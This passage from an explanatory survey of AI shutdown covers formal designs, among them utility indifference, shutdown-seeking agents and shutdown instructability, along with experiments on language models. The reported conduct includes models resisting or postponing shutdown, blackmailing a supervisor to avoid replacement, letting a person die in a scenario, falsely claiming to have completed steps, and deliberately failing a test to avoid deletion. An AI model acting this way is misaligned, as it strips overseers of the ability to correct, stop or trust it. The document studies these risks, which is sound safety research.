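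Here the agent endangers an operator with good judgement but not a careless one. Soares and colleagues describe the same problem more generally, saying that the agent has an incentive to change programmers who would shut it down after what it regards as very good news. This flaw is serious because an overseer most needs to stop harmful plans that score well.

*Human Control*, by Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt, describes a later version called causal indifference, which Taylor proposed in 2016. The agent plans for two imagined cases, one in which it receives a shutdown order and one in which it doesn't, and assumes it can't influence the chance of either. It therefore can't raise its average score across the two cases by arranging when the order comes, and it has a reason to give the heavy machinery a stop function. But it has no reason to keep its overseer informed, and an overseer who can't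 see what is going wrong may never give the order, even if the agent is fully prepared for it.

### Learning through interruptions

In 2016, Orseau and Armstrong adapted indifference to agents that learn by trial and error. *AI Safety Gridworlds* describes their problem as how to design agents that neither seek nor avoid interruptions. In one of their solutions, an interruption replaces the agent's action with a different one.

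The learning algorithm determines whether the agent learns to avoid interruptions. Q-learning values a situation by the best action available there, while Sarsa values it by the action the agent takes. Suppose the operator keeps turning the drone back at a certain ridge. Sarsa lowers the value of reaching the ridge because the drone usually turns back there, so the drone learns to fly another way. Q-learning still values the ridge as if the drone were free to fly on. A simple change can sometimes keep algorithms like Sarsa from learning to avoid interruptions.

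*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) restates the definition of a safely interruptible agent as one that, despite interruptions, eventually learns what would have been the best policy without them. An overseer who interrupts for poor reasons doesn't teach a Q-learner to resist. But the agent has to try actions to learn about them, so an overseer who never lets it act can stop it from learning its task. The usual arrangement lets some early interruptions fail and makes them more reliable as training goes on.

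### Making shutdown the goal

Indifference requires an exact balance between two goals. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose giving the agent only one final goal, to be shut down. They argue that this goal would be easier to train, because developers could reward the agent whenever it pressed a shutdown button. An agent with free access to the button would press it before doing any useful work, so people would need to restrict its access. For example, they might lock the button in a safe and promise to open the safe once the agent has finished a job.

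The agent would usually lose by killing the person who is going to open the safe. But this protects only an overseer whom the agent expects to help. An overseer who keeps the agent from its shutdown button is an obstacle, and Goldstein and Robinson consider an agent that disempowers people first in case they block its attempt to shut down. They reply that a direct attempt at shutdown would be more reliable, and that people who noticed such a plan could let the agent shut down. Their reply depends on people noticing the plan in time.

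The agent could also manipulate people into pressing the button, as Soares and colleagues warned. Suppose the agent has an 80% chance of finishing its job, and the overseer has promised to press the button when it does. If the overseer is sure to keep the promise, frightening them into pressing early is better for the agent only if it works more than 80% of the time. If the overseer forgets half of such promises, honest work succeeds 40% of the time, and manipulation only has to work more often than that. The agent therefore has more reason to manipulate an overseer who is easily frightened or unreliable about promises.

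A vigilant overseer can also make the problem worse. People normally shut down an agent that behaves badly, but this agent would treat the shutdown as a reward. Shutting it down at the first sign of trouble therefore rewards minor misbehaviour. If the overseer is inattentive, the agent may have a reason to do something more alarming to get shut down.

Goldstein and Robinson think people can design agents that don't misbehave to get themselves turned off. If an agent that should draw cute animals starts producing disturbing pictures for this purpose, people can restart it with a "slow shutdown", which first cuts its computing power until it is still running but can no longer manipulate anyone. Misbehaviour is then a slower route to shutdown than doing the job. Goldstein and Robinson accept that the first attempts may fail, but expect the failures to be safe. That seems reasonable for an agent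 that produces disturbing pictures, but less so for one whose quickest way to alarm people is to hurt someone.

The design's main attraction is that it can work as a tripwire. The agent's primary goal is to be shut down, and its secondary goal is to be helpful. If people worry about hacking, they can put the off button in a safe that opens to anyone who can break its codes, so an agent that learns to hack will use the skill to turn itself off. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, by Vincent Conitzer, extends this to two nested sandboxes, which are restricted computing environments. The inner sandbox is deliberately weak, with the off button just outside it, and the outer one is as strong as possible.

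Conitzer also suggests using an overseer's gullibility by setting up a public website that opens the inner sandbox as soon as anyone visits it. An agent able to talk its overseer into something dangerous could presumably talk them into visiting the website. It would prefer to do that, because opening the sandbox gives it direct access to the button that turns it off. The agent would therefore turn itself off sooner if its overseer were easier to influence.

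This works only if every dangerous ability also gives the agent an easy way out of the inner sandbox, so the designers have to anticipate all such abilities. Conitzer's informal proof of safety also assumes that abilities grow gradually enough for people to test a system that can escape the inner sandbox before they build a dangerous one. It further assumes that this system presses the button immediately and that people then stop building stronger systems. The last assumption may be the hardest to meet, because a company that wants its product to keep working could strengthen the inner sandbox instead. People might also depend on an agent for years before it finds a way to turn itself off.

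### No preference between short and long runs

An agent could also have no preference about when it is shut down. Thornley proposed that an agent have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens from the start of a run until shutdown.

Suppose a coin-collecting agent prefers a short run with two coins to a short run with one, but has no preference between either of these and a long run with three. Adding a coin to the short run doesn't make the agent prefer it to the long run. This is possible only because the agent's preferences have gaps, so Thornley's Second Theorem, which assumes there are none, doesn't apply.

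Under a further rule for uncertain choices, the agent compares its options separately for each possible length and rejects any option that is worse at some lengths and better at none. Suppose the operator might ground the drone early, and killing them would use up a missile worth 1 point. Attacking would leave the drone 1 point worse off whether it flies for one hour or ten. An attack would also make a long flight more likely, but the drone gives this no weight. It therefore leaves the operator alone, even if they ground it often and for bad reasons.

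In the original story, however, the operator refuses individual strikes rather than grounding the drone, and a refusal doesn't shorten the flight. On a flight that passes ten sites, the drone expects 70 points if it waits for orders and 99 if it kills the operator first. The design therefore protects an overseer who can end the run, but not one who can only veto actions within it.

Thorstad describes experiments by Cullen and colleagues (2026), who trained agents with this kind of preference in small grid worlds. They measured an agent's *neutrality* by how evenly it spreads its choices over the possible lengths:

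neutrality = −Σ Pr(length) × log₂ Pr(length)

An agent whose runs always have the same length scores 0, and one that chooses equally between two run lengths scores 1. *Usefulness* is the number of coins an agent collects relative to the most it could have collected in a run of that length. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

This measure of usefulness leaves out the loss Thorstad objects to, which comes from passing up longer runs. In one of the grid worlds, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. Suppose the agent can collect one coin in two steps or two coins in five. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects two coins. A neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 1.5, yet both count as perfectly useful. If the longer run offered 100 coins, the neutral agent would average only 50.5. Thorstad compares the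 neutral agent to a tax dodger who reasons that he will be richer if he doesn't pay, whether or not he goes to jail, and forgets that not paying makes jail more likely.

People can recover some of this loss by deciding for themselves how long the agent runs. But then they have to judge when a longer run is worthwhile, and an overseer with poor judgement or little information may get this wrong.

The rule for uncertain choices also doesn't rank the options when one is better for short runs and another for long ones, which is probably common. The agent then needs some other way to choose, and if it weighs the lengths by their probabilities, the chance of being stopped affects its choice again. The agent may also build a helper that lacks its unusual preferences, since an ordinary goal-seeking program is simpler to write. Near-perfect scores in grid worlds are weak evidence about either problem.

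### Ranking obedience above the task

Nayebi gives the agent five separate utilities, in order of priority:

1. Deference is worth +1 if the agent proposes its action and waits, and −1 if it acts alone or switches itself off.
2. Switch access falls if the agent makes the off switch easier or harder to use than it would have been if the agent had done nothing.
3. Truthfulness is worth +1 if everything the agent tells the overseer is true, and −1 otherwise.
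4. Caution falls if the agent's action changes what people could still achieve afterwards, which discourages irreversible steps.
5. The task utility measures how well things turn out for the overseer, and lies between −B and B.

The agent maximises a weighted sum, with weights α₁ to α₅ chosen so that the lower utilities can never outweigh deference. The most important condition is

α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅

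In the drone example, at most 20 points are at stake in one strike, so B is 20. Suppose α₃ is 100, α₄ is 90 and α₅ is 1. The right-hand side is then 100 + 45 + 20 = 165, so α₁ could be 170. If the agent acted alone, it would lose 2 × 170 = 340 in deference and gain at most 330 from the others (200 through truthfulness, 90 through caution and 40 through the task), so it waits.

Nayebi proves that this holds in a single round of the partially observable off-switch game, whatever each side knows and however often the overseer makes mistakes. But Nayebi also proves that an agent can defer perfectly and still do harm on average. An operator who vetoed every good strike and allowed every bad one would produce an average value of 0.3 × (−20) = −6. The agent would still wait for this operator every time, although acting alone would be worth 1.

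The ranking can also remove a useful safeguard, the agent's willingness to switch itself off. If a strike were equally likely to be worth 10 or −20, an assistance agent with a careless overseer would switch itself off. Nayebi's agent would score lower on deference if it did so, so it proposes the strike and relies on the operator to refuse. If the operator approves everything, the average outcome is −5.

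Nayebi needs two more assumptions to guarantee that people don't lose on average. The overseer must turn the agent off whenever the action looks worse than a shutdown on the information they have, and a shutdown must do no harm on average. Truthfulness helps only up to a point, because an agent can withhold information without lying. The task utility gives it some reason to share information that would improve the decision.

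The agent loses utility if it breaks a working switch, but not if it leaves a broken one alone or does not wake a sleeping overseer. The design therefore falls short of the 2015 requirement to repair or report broken safety measures.

For longer tasks, Nayebi requires any agent that the first one builds to inherit the same five utilities, which indifference doesn't ensure. The proof also bounds how often an agent fails if it has learned its utilities imperfectly, but only under very demanding conditions. Three safety margins must each exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the value the agent places on the next round relative to the current one, and M is the sum of the weights, with the last weight multiplied by B. The smallest margin is always less than α₄, and M is always more than 4.5α₄, so γ must be less than 0.1. An agent that values the next round at less than a tenth of the current one would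 be of little use for long projects.

### Shutdown instructability

The definition that Carey and Everitt propose covers the agent and the human together. An agent is *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

- *Obedience*: it shuts down whenever the human asks, and so does anything it has built.
- *Vigilance*: it makes sure that the human asks for a shutdown whenever continuing looks worse than stopping, on the information the human has.
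- *Caution*: shutting it down does no harm on average, so it can't avoid a shutdown by making itself indispensable.

An agent that meets all three conditions does no harm on average. When continuing looks worse than stopping, the human asks the agent to stop, and it does. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping, and stopping is at worst neutral.

Obedience guarantees only that the agent stops on request. The guarantee against harm also requires a vigilant human, meaning one who orders every necessary stop but may also order any number of unnecessary ones. The table applies this to the drone, where 70% of strikes are worth 10 and 30% are worth −20.

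| Operator | Vigilant? | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Vetoes all bad strikes and 60% of good ones | Yes | 2.8 |
| Vetoes everything | Yes | 0 |
| Has a broken camera and approves everything | Yes | 1 |
| Judges perfectly but is asleep nine times in ten | No | 1.6 |
| Gets every decision backwards | No | −6 |

The operator with the broken camera counts as vigilant because they can't tell good strikes from bad and a strike is worth 1 on average. The sleepy operator does better in the example, but with no guarantee. If bad strikes were worth −60, the sleepy operator would average −9.2, while the operator with the broken camera, if they knew the odds, would refuse every strike and average 0. Missing information can make the agent less useful without breaking the guarantee, but inattention or a tendency to approve bad actions can break it.

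Unlike the agent in Nayebi's design, a shutdown-instructable agent has to compensate for a weak overseer. It may need to wake the overseer or explain its plans more clearly. If nothing works, it can stay off or take only actions that the overseer would have no reason to stop.

Carey and Everitt propose building such an agent by letting it pursue any goal subject to the three conditions. But to check for vigilance and caution, the agent has to know what is good for the human, and an agent that knew this would need instructions much less. They suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan's merits in front of the human, but acknowledge that existing methods probably cannot ensure vigilance with certainty. The definition also permits some manipulation. For example, an agent could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, as long as they were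 better off overall.

### The case for deferring to a poor overseer

An agent with no incentive to resist a stop will also accept stops that do harm. If the operator vetoes everything, a drone that obeys gives up the average of 1 point per strike that it could have expected by acting alone. The loss would be much larger if an overseer panicked and stopped an agent that could have prevented an epidemic.

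That 1 point is the drone's own estimate, so designers have to allow for error. Suppose that, with probability e, a programming fault makes the drone misjudge its targets and every strike is really worth −20 points. Obeying the operator who vetoes everything then gives up 1 point with probability 1 − e and saves 20 with probability e, so it is worthwhile if e is above 1/21, or about 5%. The drone can't reliably make this calculation itself, because the fault may also affect its estimate of e.

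Carey and Everitt give another argument, which holds even if the agent is right about what people want now. They imagine a chatbot that manipulates its user and ignores the user's instructions, but shuts down exactly when that is best for the user. If the user later starts to care about being obeyed, the same behaviour harms them. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent is certain to leave people no worse off than a shutdown would, after any change in their values that leaves them vigilant, if and only if it obeys them and ensures their vigilance.

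Both arguments support accepting a wrong veto but not obeying every order, since an overseer with poor judgement can also order something harmful. Carey and Everitt accept that designers must sometimes limit what users can make a system do.

### Refusing an order and resisting a shutdown

In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) argue that a machine that always does what people ask may be unsafe. A robot guide dog should ignore the order "go" if a driver is about to run a red light. A nurse robot should postpone a request for water if another patient is having a heart attack, and an assistant should refuse to send phishing emails.

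Slavkovik and colleagues want every refusal to come with reasons, so that the user can judge whether the machine has made a mistake. Users who accept responsibility for the result could override many refusals, including those made on legal or ethical grounds. They would need an emergency to override a refusal that protects the machine, and could never override one that protects other people. The guide dog example fits this scheme awkwardly. Slavkovik and colleagues say that nobody should be able to force the dog into traffic, but their summary lets users override refusals that protect only the user.

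*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) also starts from guide dogs, which trainers teach to disobey unsafe commands. In Mirsky's five-step model, the agent keeps a standing goal such as the handler's safety, interprets the immediate instruction, infers the plan behind it, checks the plan against both goals, and deals with any conflict. It may suggest an alternative, ask a question or override the command. A guide robot might see that a harmless left turn leads to a crossing its handler can't use safely, and propose another route before they get there. This design helps an overseer who lacks information, and it usually leaves the decision to them.

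Most of these refusals involve doing less than was asked, whereas an agent that resists a shutdown does more than its overseer permits. If a guide dog is wrong to refuse to cross a road, its handler can find another way across, but if an agent is wrong to resist a shutdown, nobody may be able to correct it. An agent can therefore refuse to send phishing emails and still let anyone with the authority turn it off. Utility indifference and shutdown instructability are compatible with such refusals because they concern what happens when somebody orders a stop. Nayebi's agent could propose a harmless alternative and wait.

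At the higher levels of autonomy, Mirsky does allow an agent to take control from a human for a limited time, and a warehouse robot to break out of its fenced area to remove explosives from a fire. A robot that can decide when its limits no longer apply has the same problem as a confident assistance agent, because the decision depends on its own judgement, which may be wrong. Mirsky also notes that people could exploit an agent's ability to disobey to make it override its own safeguards. Mirsky proposes limiting this autonomy by beginning with agents that fully share their team's goals, defining clearly when they may act alone, and leaving ultimate control with the human designers.

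Shutting an agent down isn't always safe. A surgical robot can't safely stop in the middle of a stitch, and Carey and Everitt mention a system that runs an electricity network. They suggest that a proper shutdown should end the agent's influence and hand control back responsibly. A robot that finishes its stitch before stopping isn't resisting shutdown if its designers decided in advance that it should. But someone must be able to take over, and an overseer who has spent months approving everything the robot proposed may no longer be able to finish the operation.

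## What current AI models do when they face shutdown

Unlike the agents in these designs and in Trazzi's gridworld, large language models don't have goals that somebody wrote down, and they may not have goals at all. So researchers put models in situations where stopping conflicts with a task and count how often they fail to stop. The rates range from zero to more than 90%, and researchers disagree about what causes the high ones.

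### Shutdown requests in the middle of a task

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) took recordings of AI agents working on software tasks, cut each recording off at a chosen point, inserted a shutdown request, and noted what a model did next. The model could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or first check a digital signature to confirm the request came from the authorised operator. A model that postponed, refused or continued the task counted as not complying.

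The tests covered seven models and used 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections. SWE-bench Verified consists of bugs to fix, Terminal-Bench 2 of command-line tasks, and SWE-chat of real developers' sessions with a coding agent. With six versions of the request and ten insertion points, there were 63,000 tests in total. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 failed in at most 0.3% of tests in each collection, while Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B failed in 11.7% of tests on Terminal-Bench.

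In a smaller set of runs, the models had no way to check who had sent the request. Biyani and colleagues also hid unauthorised shutdown requests in files and query results that the models read while working. The right response to these was to continue the task. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench.

| Model | Did not comply, signature available | Did not comply, no signature | Stopped for a hidden request (of 32) |
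|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Some of the non-compliance without a signature may be sensible caution, since the request could have come from anyone. This explanation fits Fable 5 well, because it ignored nearly all the hidden requests but always complied on Terminal-Bench when it could check the sender. Qwen often kept working even when a signature was available, so caution explains its behavior less well.

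Caution about the sender can't explain the cases where a model confirmed the request was genuine and still didn't stop. These made up 61% of non-compliant responses on SWE-chat, 25% on SWE-bench and 11% on Terminal-Bench, or between 0.2% and 0.8% of all tests. Some look like mistakes. In 18.5% of the non-compliant SWE-chat responses whose reasons the study classified, the model agreed to stop but used the command for postponing. In about a quarter, it said the task came first.

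Compliance also varied with the reason given for the shutdown. Models complied most often when the request said the task had been cancelled, with failure rates of 0.5%, 1.1% and 0.3% in the three collections. For a scheduled shutdown, the rates were 1.0%, 6.4% and 1.2%. An agent that cares only about finishing its task would behave this way, because it has little to lose by stopping once nobody wants the result. But the requests differed in several ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

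Biyani and colleagues point out that their method measures only what a model does after it receives a request to stop. An agent that managed its operator so well that the operator never made such a request would get a perfect score.

### How the wording of instructions changes the rates

In work published in 2026, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave models a chance to prevent a shutdown. As Thorstad describes the experiment, thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems and learned partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it answered later problems anyway. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

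Instructions to allow the shutdown lowered the rates. GPT-5's rate fell to 0% and o3's to 2%, but Grok 4's fell only to 72%. Adding that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task lowered Grok 4's rate to 67%, and telling the model that shutdown took priority over any other instruction lowered it to 2%.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (July 2025) reports a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but with a stricter measure that counts anything other than an immediate shutdown as a failure. Each rate comes from 1,000 runs.

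| Condition | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Told that shutdown takes priority over the task | 100% |
| Told this, and that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Asked to shut down only after finishing the task | 100% |

The instructions that worked for Gemini also brought o3 and OpenAI's o4-mini to 100% compliance, over 500 runs each. The researchers concluded that the models had been unsure which of two instructions to follow, and that the experiment gave little evidence of a drive to survive. They did not claim that their wording would work everywhere. They also tried the clearer instructions from the team behind the original experiment, which were less effective than their own.

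One commenter objected that the models had worked out that avoiding shutdown would help them finish the task, and that clearer instructions merely outweighed this reasoning. A reply distinguished an agent that avoids shutdown because it would interrupt its task from one that training has made generally inclined to preserve itself. The results fit the first kind and provide no evidence for the second. This reading seems right, but it offers limited reassurance, because the formal models predict that the first kind will also resist shutdown.

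Thorstad adds that most of the resistance that remained under clearer instructions came from one of the thirteen models, and that continuing would have caused no harm. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a model would resist shutdown when continuing would cause a disaster.

### Models facing replacement

Anthropic's 2025 study of "agentic misalignment", by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, used higher-stakes scenarios. In the best-known one, Claude Opus 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. It threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. This is managing an overseer rather than removing one, since the supervisor could still have shut the model down later. Models from several developers behaved similarly, and instructions forbidding this reduced the blackmail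 but did not eliminate it.

The study also included a scenario in which a person's death would prevent the replacement, the closest these experiments came to testing removal. The LessWrong post *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction* reports that some models reasoned their way to letting the person die, and that explicit safety instructions did not reliably stop them. This shows that a model can make that choice in a story built to make it tempting, but not how often a model would do so in ordinary use.

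*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) tested newer models in a wider range of situations. A simulated human gives an agent a decision about itself, such as whether to accept shutdown, hand its work to a replacement or report its own fault. The study defines self-preservation as anything that prevents, delays or reverses the agent's shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining, and it also counts protests from an agent that then complies. The self-preservation rate was 26.4% across 15 models and 6,944 episodes. In 70% of the self-preservation cases, the step that the human needed never happened.

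Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, and Claude Opus 5.5 also had one of the lowest. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest, at 64%, followed by Claude Haiku 5.5 at 61%. These two high rates reflect different behavior. Haiku handed the decision back to the human in 43% of its cases. The study counts this as delay because the human had asked the agent to decide, though an assistance agent that was unsure what the human wanted would do the same. Gemini 3.1 Pro more often acted covertly or intervened directly, and it blocked the step in nearly nine cases out of ten.

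An overseer who reads only what the agent writes would miss much of this. In 35% of the self-preservation cases, the agent promised to take the step but never did, and in another 9% it falsely claimed to have taken it. Zhang and colleagues recommend checking tamper-proof records of the agent's actions as well as the conversation.

### Whether models can derive the incentive

A model could resist shutdown without understanding why that would help it, or understand the reason and still comply. Clark tested the understanding separately. He gave eight models, each from a different developer or model family, an abstract description of an agent with a settled goal that requires it to keep running. People can override the agent, and it sees no value in being corrected. The models then had to say what follows. He registered the scoring rules in advance and looked for three steps:

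1. The possibility of an override lowers how much of its goal the agent can expect to achieve.
2. This holds whatever the goal is.
3. The agent therefore has a reason to make an override less likely or less damaging.

In the main experiment, eight models gave 79 answers, about ten each. The first step appeared in 76 answers, the second in 78 and the third in 60. Six models completed all three steps in most of their answers. Only 11 answers used terms from the literature, such as "corrigible", and none named an author or a published result. The models therefore seem to have reasoned from the premises rather than recited the argument.

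In a pilot with one answer per model, Clark described the override as outside the agent's control. All eight models recognised the loss, but three did not conclude that the agent had a reason to act. When Clark made clear that people's readiness to use the override could change, no model rejected that conclusion on the grounds that the agent lacked control. In the main experiment, one model twice declined to conclude that there was any loss, because the description did not indicate that anyone would ever use the override. These objections concern the two quantities in the condition for removal: the chance of an intervention and the agent's ability to reduce it.

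The test was small, seventeen answers were cut short, and the single AI model that scored the answers could see which model had written each one. The test's more basic limit is that a model can explain why an agent would want to do something without wanting to do it itself. Clark accepts that the test shows nothing about what any deployed model wants.

### A goal, confusion or a test

Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to comply in at most 1.1% of tests in any collection when it could verify a ShutdownMod request, but it showed self-preservation in 64% of SurvAIval episodes. The studies measure different things, but a gap this large makes it unlikely that the model has a single, stable drive to survive in every setting.

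Confusion over instructions explains much of the resistance in the maths experiments, where clearer priorities almost eliminated it. Confusion is a poor explanation when a model verifies a request, acknowledges it and writes that its task comes first. It also does not explain why models' behaviour would depend on whether breaking a rule is useful.

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven realistic office and computing tasks, two of which involved an approaching shutdown of a machine or a training run. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, and the researchers changed one condition at a time over 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 5.1% of runs, and two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of those cases. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it.

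When the official procedure could not complete the task, the models used the forbidden shortcut in 37 of 210 runs, up from 4. When the shortcut was permitted, they used it 7.6 percentage points less often if it no longer helped. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference, and language about their existence made almost no difference. We would expect this pattern if the models were motivated to complete the task. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users, and in most cases the model had tried the official procedure first.

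In the control run of Google DeepMind's experiment, every model shut down once its task was finished. Together with the earlier results, this suggests that models resist shutdown because of their task rather than because they value staying on for its own sake.

Some of the SurvAIval results are harder to fit into that account. Self-preservation blocked the required step in 24% of episodes when the agent faced permanent deletion, but in 12% when it faced restriction instead. An agent taking a short knowledge test also deliberately gave wrong answers in 24% of episodes if a high score would lead to its replacement and deletion, but in only 5% if the score had no such consequence. The task was the same in both cases, so the difference suggests that the agent's own fate can affect its behavior.

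This seems to conflict with Google DeepMind's finding that the threat of replacement made no difference. The results may differ because Google DeepMind told the model exactly what to do, while the human in SurvAIval leaves the decision to the agent. A weak preference for staying on could influence an agent that is free to decide, yet not be strong enough to make it disobey a clear order.

In other SurvAIval comparisons, agents protected people's work. A coding agent asked to uninstall itself and delete its memory showed self-preservation in 10% of episodes, but in 54% when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. An assistance agent might also hesitate in that case, and an overseer who didn't know about the notes would probably want it to.

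Researchers also disagree about whether models behave this way because prompts stress the importance of a goal. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), a Google DeepMind team found that scheming for self-preservation almost disappeared when prompts lacked such language. Dawn Song, whose team studied models that protect other models from shutdown, told the magazine that her team's prompts did not stress the importance of a goal. Such language may therefore increase the behaviour without being necessary for it.

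The remaining explanation is that models recognise the experiment as a test, which can make them resist shutdown more or less often. In Anthropic's study, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the supervisor in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was being evaluated. But a model that suspects a test may resist more if it thinks it is supposed to get around the obstacle. In Google DeepMind's experiment, Gemini sometimes took the shutdown notice for part of the puzzle. It wondered about this in 33% of the runs where it failed to comply. After a warning, it failed less often, and it wondered about this in 89% of the remaining failures.

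Neither comparison establishes cause, because the models that suspected a test may have differed in other ways from those that didn't. When Zhang and colleagues told some agents that they were being evaluated, self-preservation fell only from 68% to 60%. Two of the three models whose reasoning they saved called almost every episode a test and still showed self-preservation. Recognizing the test is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of self-preservation in SurvAIval, though it remains a serious problem for the blackmail result.

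ShutdownMod's recordings of real developers help with this problem. Two other AI models judged how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. After the shutdown request, their scores averaged 0.79 for SWE-chat transcripts, compared with 0.95 for SWE-bench and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench. Models failed to comply more often on SWE-chat than on SWE-bench, but less often than on Terminal-Bench, so the failure rate doesn't consistently rise or fall with how artificial a test looks.

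*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025 and rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible". The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the size of the risk. None of the 19 studies gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour outside the laboratory. The newer experiments use more realistic tasks and better controls, so they are more informative about causes, but they still take place in simulated or replayed settings.

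### Overseers who differ in competence

None of these experiments varies how well the overseer judges, how much it knows or how likely it is to step in, and no other published study appears to do so. The formal models' central prediction, that an agent's incentive to escape its overseer depends on these things, is therefore untested in language models.

Some studies have varied conditions related to the overseer's competence. In SurvAIval, whether anyone would review the agent's actions had no significant effect on how often it blocked the required step. But a later review is different from a chance of being stopped, and in the scenarios that tested this, the human fell silent after handing over the decision, so the agent had no active overseer to escape. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also varied monitoring, but other conditions had the largest effects. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment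 in which telling one model that the user would later read its spreadsheet raised scheming by up to 25 percentage points, and others in which models behaved differently when told that nobody was watching. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) offers models points for accepting a period of oversight or shutdown and varies the length of that period. This could measure aversion to oversight, but not how models respond to the overseer's mistakes.

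Two other conditions in SurvAIval are closer to the theory. Agents blocked the step less often when the work was less likely to fail without them, which fits Arbital's argument about how well people can manage alone. They also blocked it less often when the human was less willing to accept harm to others. That condition changes what the overseer appears to value, which could affect how much an agent trusts their decisions, but it doesn't change their ability to judge a situation.

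An experimenter could test this directly by showing a model the past decisions of each operator in the drone example and seeing which operator it tries to avoid. A fixed-goal agent has more reason to avoid the overcautious operator than the one who tosses a coin, because the overcautious operator stops more strikes. An assistance agent would defer to the overcautious operator and bypass the coin-tosser. A model that had simply learned to obey would avoid neither.
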